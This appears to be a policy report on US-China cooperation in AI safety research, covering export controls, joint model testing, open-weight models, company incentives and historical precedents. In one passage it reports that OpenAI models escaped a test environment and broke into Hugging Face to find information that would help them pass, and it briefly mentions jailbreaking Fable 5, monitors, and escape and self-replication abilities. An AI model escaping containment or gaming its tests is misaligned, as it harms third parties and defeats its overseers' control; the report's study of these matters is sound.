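The two examples fit the ranking, but it is easy to find others that don't. A joint test for biased answers is an evaluation, yet it reveals almost nothing. A joint standard for protecting a model's weights from theft is a protocol, but the people writing it might reveal weaknesses in their own defences, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Projects within an area differ so much that the area is only a rough guide, so the four questions are more useful than the ratings.

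The ratings are also opinions. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so it is best read as an informed Western view of what each side might fear. Two authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS dialogues, and Bengio helped convene the dialogues. The paper cites the Venice dialogue as a place where scientists proposed cooperation on verification. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but the dialogue and the paper are not independent endorsements.

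Protocols look safest partly because the framework covers technical risks, while the dangers of protocols are mostly political. States and companies have used international standards to favour their own products. For example, a trade agreement obliges countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones, and China has used this rule to hold foreign companies to telecommunications standards that Chinese firms had promoted. Bucknall and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions. Protocols also record existing knowledge, so scientists who choose them for their safety may learn little.

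The paper does not compare benefits, and it warns against concluding that evaluations and infrastructure are off limits. Xiao lists evaluation methods first among the subjects on which the two countries could agree about malfunctioning AI, along with testing before release and incident reporting. She proposes that a joint technical group meet regularly to discuss them. The benefit of this cooperation could easily outweigh a moderate risk, because a country that cannot test its models reliably may release a dangerous one without knowing it.

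The ranking changes a good deal for scientists who want to avoid depending on governments. Verifying computing use requires access to guarded buildings, and an incident protocol has little effect until a regulator or company adopts it. Evaluations carry more risk, but two university laboratories can run one on a model they have both downloaded.

### Permissive action links

The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. A terrorist who steals the weapon or an officer who acts without orders therefore cannot set it off. American officials wanted their enemy's weapons to be secure because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have hit American cities.

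The early PAL was very well suited to sharing by the four tests. It did not make a bomb more powerful or a missile more accurate. It was simple enough for Americans to explain without describing the weapon it was attached to, and Soviet engineers could build their own version, so neither side had to trust a device made by the other.

AI safety techniques are often harder than PALs to separate from the systems they protect. Training a model on human ratings to improve its behavior changes the model itself and usually makes it more useful as well. Explaining an AI safety idea is also closer to handing over the technology. An engineer who heard about PALs still had to design and install one, while anyone who heard about "think step by step" could use it immediately. The closest match to a PAL would be a safeguard outside the model, such as a monitor that stops it from carrying out certain commands,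 or a method of protecting weights from theft.

The exchange also went only one way, and the Soviet Union did not have to share anything in return or do any joint research. American officials decided what to reveal. A company engineer who tried something similar today on his own authority might break the law.

### Joint tests by state institutes

The most developed joint testing of AI takes place between governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. China was not among them. In December 2025, the network adopted a new name that omits the word "safety".

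In its strategy, quoted by RAND, the American institute wanted the network to help spread good practice so that other countries would adopt it "to the greatest extent possible". In 2024 the members tried out a joint test using software that two of them had already built, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release.

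Governments created the institutes that do this joint testing, and they also pay the staff and choose the partners. Most of the members are allies. The testing shows that testers from different countries can agree on a procedure and run it, but the partners had much less to fear from one another than Americans and Chinese do.

Private researchers can still use the tools. Inspect is free to download, so the laboratories in Beijing and California could run the same test in the same way without either joining the network. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software like this probably exposes no sensitive information. Using it would remove differences in test setup, a common reason two laboratories get different results.

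### Studying a rival's model without asking

When a developer releases a model's weights, foreign researchers can study the model without an invitation. A laboratory in California can download a Chinese model, ask it the same question thousands of times, examine its internal calculations, and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A laboratory in Beijing with the same file can repeat each measurement. The Cold War cases lacked this advantage, since Soviet scientists could not have sent American colleagues a warhead to take apart.

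A laboratory that studies a rival's open-weight model may have no access to the training data, and it learns nothing about the developer's unreleased models or the filters and monitoring the developer adds when it runs the model as a service. The developer's staff also do not have to answer questions. Scientists who study a rival's model this way are not yet cooperating with the people who built it, though they would have something concrete to discuss if they met.

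Americans can also study the best Chinese models in more depth than Chinese scientists can study the best American ones, because most leading American models are closed, while Chinese companies release the weights of some of theirs. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the American frontier.

Either side could restrict this channel. American officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies after some in Washington accused them of training their models on the output of American ones. A Chinese developer could keep its next model private, and export law may limit what others can publish. There is suspicion in China too, where a government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's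 Claude and Alibaba then told its staff not to use Claude. Hidden flaws in a downloaded model endanger companies that rely on it, but safety researchers with isolated computers have reason to look for them.

### What the Chinese model did at Hugging Face

Writers often cite the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as an example of how the United States and China depend on each other. Xiao writes that an open model from Z.ai helped to contain it. Fortune (2026) goes further, reporting that Hugging Face used the Chinese model to detect the attack and understand its scope. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, also writes that the company used it to detect and respond to the breach.

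Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a narrower role for the model. The company says the attack was detected by a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, but does not name those models. Its staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked it because it was full of real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then ran the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

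From the analysis, they learned the order of events, which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and which activity was only a decoy. It took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face separately lists the steps that ended the intrusion, without mentioning GLM-5.2: the staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. A list of the stolen credentials would help the staff replace them, so Xiao's wording is defensible if "contain" covers the investigation. The company's account does not support the claim that the Chinese model detected the attack.

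Sherman uses the case to argue against banning Chinese models in the United States, because a ban would have left Hugging Face with tools that refused to help. This is a fair argument for access to a capable open model, but a weaker one for access to Chinese models in particular, because an equally good American open model would have worked as well. Hugging Face valued being able to run the model on its own systems, which also kept the stolen data in-house, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Its account does not suggest that anyone at Z.ai took part or knew.

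On 21 July OpenAI (2026) connected the incident to a test of its own models. According to Sherman, the models had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them pass. Bucknall and colleagues treat sabotage as something a foreign partner might do. Laboratories that share a testing system would also have to protect it from the model they are testing. If a model escaped from a system run jointly by Americans and Chinese, each government might at first suspect the other.

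## The laws that govern shared research on both sides

No general law in the United States or China prohibits the laboratories in California and Beijing from testing an AI model together. But several laws apply to parts of the project, and the relevant ones change between the first email and the published paper. Whether the material is already public matters a great deal at nearly every step.

### The first email

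The first email is lawful if it contains only a proposal and published papers. The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control exports of civilian goods, software and technology, especially those with military uses. The regulations don't cover published technology, so the Californians may send it to almost anyone.

Researchers may usually discuss unpublished work too, because the regulations exempt fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The exemption applies before publication, as long as the researchers intend to publish. It also covers most sharing at universities that would otherwise count as a deemed export, so a Chinese doctoral student in California can work on such a project without a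 licence.

Researchers lose the exemption if a sponsor can forbid publication, although a sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets. The exemption also covers only what the research produces, so a company's confidential model doesn't become exempt when a university uses it in an open study.

The Californians also have to check who their partner is. Americans need a licence to send anything the regulations cover to the foreign organisations on Commerce's Entity List. Commerce added Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. Hugging Face used Z.ai's model to investigate its intrusion, and the Beijing academy belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, so the list includes some obvious partners for safety research. Americans may still talk to a listed organisation, download its open models and send it published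 work, but they need a licence to give it confidential code or technical help that the research exemption doesn't cover.

Chinese exporters can send most technology abroad without a licence once they register the contract, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. They need a licence for technology that the government's export catalogue lists as restricted, and they may not export technology it lists as prohibited. Proposing a study does not by itself transfer any technology.

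### Money and travel

A project funded by a foundation avoids the conditions attached to American federal grants, but its researchers may still be subject to some of them, because many hold federal grants for other work. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, federal agencies may not fund anyone who takes part in a "malign" foreign talent programme, and applicants must disclose their foreign appointments and support.

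The US Defense Department also publishes a list of foreign institutions whose conduct it considers a risk to research. It is known as the 1286 list, after a section of a 2018 law. In August 2026 the department told 30 universities to audit all their cooperation with listed institutions, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (2026). Even a privately funded project with a listed institution could therefore cause trouble for a university that takes military research money.

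The United States and China have had a science agreement since 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research, and the American side said it excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The agreement covers cooperation between government agencies, so universities never needed it to work together, but they can no longer easily cite it when an official asks why they are collaborating on AI.

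Visas are a more immediate problem. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they had ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. President Biden kept the rule. A consular officer could refuse a visa to a member of the Beijing team because of where she studied, even if her current laboratory does no military work.

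China reportedly restricts travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned, much as Soviet scientists did for Pugwash. The guidance was informal, and a junior university researcher would find it hard to know whether it applied to her. The teams could meet in Singapore, in line with Xiao's proposal for meetings in third countries, but US export law would still apply to the Americans there.

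### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Next, the teams must choose a model. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so the Beijing team cannot simply open an account with either company. The California team could test a closed American model and share the results, but in June 2026 this would have become impossible with Anthropic's two most advanced models.

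On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give any "foreign person" access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement applied equally to a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in Berkeley and a Canadian engineer in Toronto. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

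Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

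Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

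A safety finding prompted the order. A researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Officials feared that attackers could use the method for hacking. Anthropic said the problem was narrow and also affected models that had been on sale for months. At least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research, Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The laboratories in California and Beijing would be looking for this kind of weakness, and if they reported one, the government's response might cut off the foreign half of the team.

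The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after a review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, but he did not explain in his statement what the department had required.

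Anthropic's foreign scientists lost access to models their employer had built, and could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks. Outside researchers of every nationality lost access to both models. Institutions in about 15 countries had been using Mythos to look for security weaknesses, Gordon reports, so some defensive work probably stopped too. An 18-day interruption would not ruin most studies, but a team that had run half its tests before 12 June would not have known when, or whether, it could run the rest.

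The exemptions show how the government might treat joint research in future. Lutnick approved particular organisations and gave their foreign staff access too. A Chinese citizen at an approved American company could regain access to Mythos 5 before an American professor whose university was not on the list. Hoefer points out that when a department makes policy by letter, each decision becomes a precedent without the public consultation that a normal rule requires.

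### China's draft of October 2026

The laboratories could choose a Chinese model instead. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

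According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a large model would need an export licence if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. The requirement would apply to the model's weights, source code and architecture, as well as to the most important versions saved during training and to methods of training the model or running it faster.

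The first two tests can give different results for the same model. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. A common estimate of training compute is

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × pieces of text

Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them at a time and trains on 40 trillion pieces of text. Training it takes 6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²), or about 1.4 × 10²⁵, calculations. The model is over the size threshold but has used only about a seventh of the 10²⁶ calculations in the other test. The best Chinese models are roughly in this position. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites estimates that none had passed 10²⁶ calculations by 20 October, while four, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters.

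The top-ten test is vague. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large platforms without naming any, and rankings often differ. A top-ten place for safety performance counts, as does one for overall performance, usage, training efficiency or other measures. A model could therefore need an export licence because it was unusually safe, and foreign safety researchers would particularly want to study it.

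Some other entries cover safety research directly. The draft would prohibit exporting AI that is highly successful at writing malicious code and evading defences. According to Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the abilities covered also include escaping from a test environment and self-replication. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if they met certain benchmarks, and so would very accurate detectors of AI-generated images and video. The draft would also prohibit exporting techniques for making microbes more dangerous, which specialists might need to describe when writing questions for a test on pathogens.

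The laboratories could still measure whether a model can do these things. They would run into difficulties if the Beijing team sent the California team an unpublished tool or a specially trained model that does them well. This seriously restricts evaluation, because testers often have to build such tools.

Chinese officials did not restrict remote access to AI models. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson explained that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreign scientist may query a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without anyone needing a licence, but a Chinese company would need one to install the same model on a foreign customer's servers. In June, by contrast, Washington had restricted access to two models even though their weights never left their developer's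 control.

The draft is not yet law, but since the day it was published, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let its owner come under foreign control. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and also covers exports already under way. Registration is not a licence. ChinaTalk found no precedent for introducing registration alongside a draft, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

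The first registrations appear to have gone smoothly. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government had reason to publicise quick approvals for famous companies, so a small university laboratory's experience may differ.

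Comments closed on 15 November. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal in an article dated 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), although they may have written it earlier. The thresholds could change before the ministries adopt them.

### Computers and data

Both teams need chips to run the test. If the model has two trillion parameters and each takes up one byte of memory, its weights fill 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone takes 25 chips.

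A Chinese university may struggle to buy a few dozen advanced chips for a test, because the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that also limits renting them abroad. Data centres now need a licence to give companies based in China and some other countries remote access to American chips with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A test on a few dozen chips is far below that limit, which Commerce seems to have set with model training in mind.

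With the same rule, Commerce formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

Chinese data law matters when the teams exchange questions, answers and participant records. Since March 2024, scientists have been able to send data abroad for academic cooperation without a government security assessment if the data contain neither personal information nor "important data". Important data are those whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Sending them abroad always requires an assessment, but researchers have to apply for one only if the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data belong to this category.

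An uplift study with 200 volunteers would normally be too small to need an assessment, but the researchers would still need a lawful basis for sharing the volunteers' details, and might have to sign a standard contract if they were sensitive. Answers without names would be simpler to share. The list of steps at which amateurs fail to make a virus is more likely to cause trouble, because an official could reasonably consider it important data.

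The United States has restricted transfers of large collections of sensitive personal data to China since April 2025. The rule covers data such as genetic and health records and would rarely affect a test of an AI model.

China's draft catalogue would also require a licence to export a model if its developer trained it on important data and offers it as a service, even if the data stayed in China. The draft makes an exception if the important data are lawfully public. It makes another if important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, including that the model does not reproduce that data. A foreign laboratory could hardly check whether a model meets the terms of the second exception, so it would have to rely on the developer.

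### Publishing the paper

The two countries treat the period before publication differently. American law exempts a result of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. The Chinese draft exempts technology that *has entered* the public domain, for example through an open release or an academic paper. If the Beijing team invented a better way to train a restricted model, it could send the paper anywhere once it was published, but the draft leaves unclear whether the team could send an early version to California.

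The ministry has promised "automatic licences" for open-source releases, joint research that uses resources abroad and work on international standards, but only for restricted technology. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised such exports could proceed once registered. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. A similar delay would inconvenience the laboratories but not seriously hinder them.

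He is more worried about the power this gives the government. Officials who approve every release today could use the same procedure to delay or block one later. The joint study would then depend on their goodwill when the scientists most need to be free to publish.

American sanctions law generally exempts the exchange of publications, and most Chinese universities are not under sanctions that would forbid dealings with them, but publishers can still be cautious. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE, a large engineering society based in New York, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It feared that an unpublished manuscript might count as an export. The society lifted the ban within days, after the department clarified the rules. Huawei's scientists had remained free to submit papers throughout.

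### What is free and what needs a licence

The table shows how the laws usually apply to a university project with no military user. The Chinese column covers both the draft catalogue and the registration duty already in force.

| What the laboratories share | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published theory, papers and public benchmarks | Free | Free |
| Weights of an open model already released | Free | Free |
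| Overall scores from a test of an open model | Free if meant for publication | Free in most cases |
| Unpublished methods for training or running a restricted model | Free if they result from fundamental research | Registration now; later a licence, perhaps automatic |
| Remote use of a closed model | Free unless Commerce orders otherwise | Free under the catalogue |
| Weights of a new model above a Chinese threshold | May need a licence if closed | Registration now; later a licence, automatic for open release |
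| Unpublished tools for finding software vulnerabilities | May need a licence | Registration now; later a licence if they meet the benchmarks |
| Powerful unpublished tools for writing malicious code | May need a licence | Registration now; later prohibited |

Without a licence, the laboratories can agree on a public benchmark, run it on an open model that both have already downloaded, and publish the scores together. China's draft export controls would not affect those copies, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. But the controls could delay the release of the next model, and a study of the old one would become less useful as more capable models appeared.

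### The governments' reasons

Both governments give AI-assisted hacking as a reason for their controls. China's commerce ministry gave the example of AI that writes malicious code. It said attackers could use such technologies against infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and that security could be at risk if non-state actors or malicious organisations obtained them. It denied targeting any country. Chinese and Western scientists emphasised much the same danger in the London statement of April 2026, so the ministry and the scientists in the private dialogues broadly agree on the threat, even though the ministry's controls make some joint work harder.

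The draft also protects Chinese industry. It covers chip design and solar panels as well as malicious code, and ChinaTalk counts the controls on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. The consultant Ryan Etzcorn calls the proposal "more than routine maintenance" in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) and notes that it targets industries where China has a growing edge. China added algorithms to the same catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

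American officials worry about losing their lead as well as about hacking. Some reports suggested the June order was partly a response to a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Hoefer warns that this account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

Accusations of copying have made the dispute worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of "distillation", and American officials took up the complaint in September 2026. A developer distils a model by sending it a very large number of questions, recording the answers and training a second model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's ability at much lower cost, and the developer doesn't need the first model's weights. Distillation is also an ordinary research technique that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models,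 so the complaint is about copying without permission.

Safety evaluation can look like copying because evaluators also send a model thousands of questions and record the answers. A safety test usually needs far fewer questions than copying does, and the testers don't train anything on the results. But a company watching for copying may not be able to tell the two apart at first, especially if some of the traffic comes from China. The laboratories could reduce suspicion by telling the developer about the test in advance and sharing scores instead of full transcripts, though they would lose some scientific detail because transcripts often show why a model failed.

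### What the China Initiative did to joint research

Scientists may avoid a lawful project if they fear investigators will misunderstand it. The main evidence comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding ties to China from the agencies that funded them, and several of these cases failed. In January 2022 they dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the department closed the programme, it acknowledged that grouping the cases together had created a harmful perception of bias.

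For their 2023 paper *Caught in the Crossfire*, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars distributed the survey, so frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, but the figures are still too high to dismiss.

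Studies of publications also suggest some harm. Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers with earlier American co-authors published lower-quality work, as measured by citations, after the Initiative began. Neither study can completely separate the effects of the investigations from those of the trade war, visa restrictions and the pandemic, but the comparison groups make a general decline in science an unlikely explanation.

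The effect on AI is much less clear, because the peak in joint AI research that Zhang and colleagues found fell mostly during the Initiative. The field was growing so quickly that new partnerships could have hidden the loss of old ones.

Collaboration then declined after the prosecutions ended, but the new chip controls and worsening relations could also explain that decline. The Initiative may still have caused some of it, because scientists may decide to work together two or three years before publishing a paper in 2023. Counting papers also misses projects that scientists were too frightened to start.

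## Company ownership, funding and the profit motive

Companies own nearly all of the most capable models, so the laboratories in Beijing and California could satisfy both governments' laws and still have no way to test those models. Companies also own most of the computing power, employ many AI safety scientists and decide what those scientists may publish. Researchers who avoid governments usually come to depend on these companies or on private donors, both of which have their own interests.

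### What the companies own

Companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent. It also estimated that about three-quarters of the world total was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch could identify only a fraction of the world's machines, so its estimates are approximate.

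A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Chinese companies still want American chips and American companies want to sell them. It cites a Reuters report that the US Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Outsiders can afford to examine a frontier model but not to build one. If an advanced chip rents for $2.50 an hour, testing an open model on 32 chips for a month (23,040 chip-hours) costs about $58,000, which a modest grant would cover. At the same price, training a model with 10²⁶ calculations, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $174 million.

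### Who pays for independent research

Private money for safety research is small by comparison. In February 2025 the American foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. The offer was unusually large for the field, but it would have covered less than a quarter of the cost of that training run. In a 2024 article in Science, 25 researchers, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Zhang, asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

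Companies can outspend the foundations. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI from inside the companies that build it (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, received $17 million in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors.

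Figures for China are much scarcer. Most Chinese safety research takes place in universities, companies and state-backed laboratories. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit that wants to fund this work must either register an office with the police, sponsored by an approved Chinese body, or work through a Chinese partner that reports each temporary activity. An American foundation that wanted to pay for the Beijing half of the joint test would therefore need official acceptance.

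Dialogues cost less than laboratories, which helps explain why private donors have kept talks going for years but have not built a joint research centre. If a meeting costs $5,000 per participant, a foundation can hold one for 40 people for $200,000.

### How commercial interests restrict research

Companies sometimes hold back findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and could delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A former employee said the company had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of seeming to retaliate against a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers about security flaws.

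Material that would help safety researchers can also help competitors. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning the model writes out before answering, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors could have trained their own models on the full text. Safety researchers wanted the full text because it may contain a model's plan to deceive someone.

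Developers' terms of use are another obstacle, because they commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards, which red teams have to do. This lets a company close the account of any tester whose results it dislikes. In 2024 more than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed a letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith.

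Employees may also become afraid to talk to outsiders, as scientists did during the China Initiative. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

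Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to do. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that warn each other about a security flaw are unlikely to violate the Act. They would run a greater risk if they agreed to delay their next models, because customers would have less to choose from. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology, although it exempts some agreements on research and common standards.

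Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of joint safety work. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of using a research agreement on pollution control to delay the technology. The companies had agreed to share patents, and the department alleged that they had also agreed that none would fit new equipment before the others. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. An agreement between AI developers could fail the same way if it let each of them avoid a costly safeguard as long as the others did.

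### Why competitors might share anyway

Nuclear power companies learned from Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 that one company's accident can damage a whole industry. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants and keep the results confidential. American, Russian and Chinese operators all belong. Cooperation was easier for them than for AI developers, because a power station in Ohio does not compete for customers with one in Ukraine.

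AI developers in both the United States and China have poor safety records to worry about. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and companies may dispute its criteria, but customers and legislators who read the grades may well lose confidence in the whole industry.

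Common standards can also save money. Makers of electrical goods can have a product tested once and use the report to obtain certificates in more than 50 countries, including the United States and China. AI has nothing similar yet. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group, suggested in March 2026 that countries explore recognising one another's evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Chinese companies can already register their models for safety assessments by CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A good score can help companies sell their models, and it would help more if foreign customers accepted it.

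### The genome rules and Celera

In the 1990s, geneticists had to choose between sharing their data and selling it. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, invited the leaders of the publicly funded effort to read the human genome to a meeting in Bermuda. They agreed to put every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours. Scientists normally waited to release data until they had published a paper. Funders then made quick release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that withheld data risked losing its funding.

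Chinese scientists joined the Human Genome Project in 1999 and sequenced about 1 percent of the genome. They worked under the same rules as the American, British, French, German and Japanese laboratories, and every partner could see the others' data almost immediately. The project is one of the best examples of American and Chinese scientists producing a shared result, but governments paid for much of the work.

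In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer set up Celera to sequence the human genome faster than the public project and sell access to it. Celera could use everything the public laboratories released and did not have to share its own data in return. Within days, the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the public project, which then brought forward its deadlines. Competition probably sped up the work, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

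Secrecy did lasting harm, however. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were already public. Celera's customers had to accept restrictions on the first group until the public project sequenced the same genes, which it had done by 2003. Williams found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on the genes Celera had held, even though its restrictions lasted two years at most. Celera eventually stopped selling the data and released them in 2005.

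### Drug companies that paid for public data

The SNP Consortium is a closer precedent for AI companies because private competitors paid for it. A SNP is a place where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Drug companies wanted a map of these differences to help find genes involved in disease, and they feared that smaller firms would patent the map and charge for it.

In April 1999 ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up a non-profit consortium to map single-letter variations in human DNA, known as SNPs. The companies contributed about $3 million each and the trust $14 million. Academic laboratories did the work, and members received the data at the same time as everyone else. The consortium also filed patent applications to prove when it had found each SNP, then abandoned them, so that nobody else could claim the discovery. The consortium had promised 300,000 SNPs in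 two years, and in February 2001 it and the public genome project published a map of 1.4 million.

The companies could share the map because they competed to sell drugs, and none planned to sell the map itself. Each paid very little compared with the cost of developing one drug. The consortium also had a narrow task, and other scientists could check its results.

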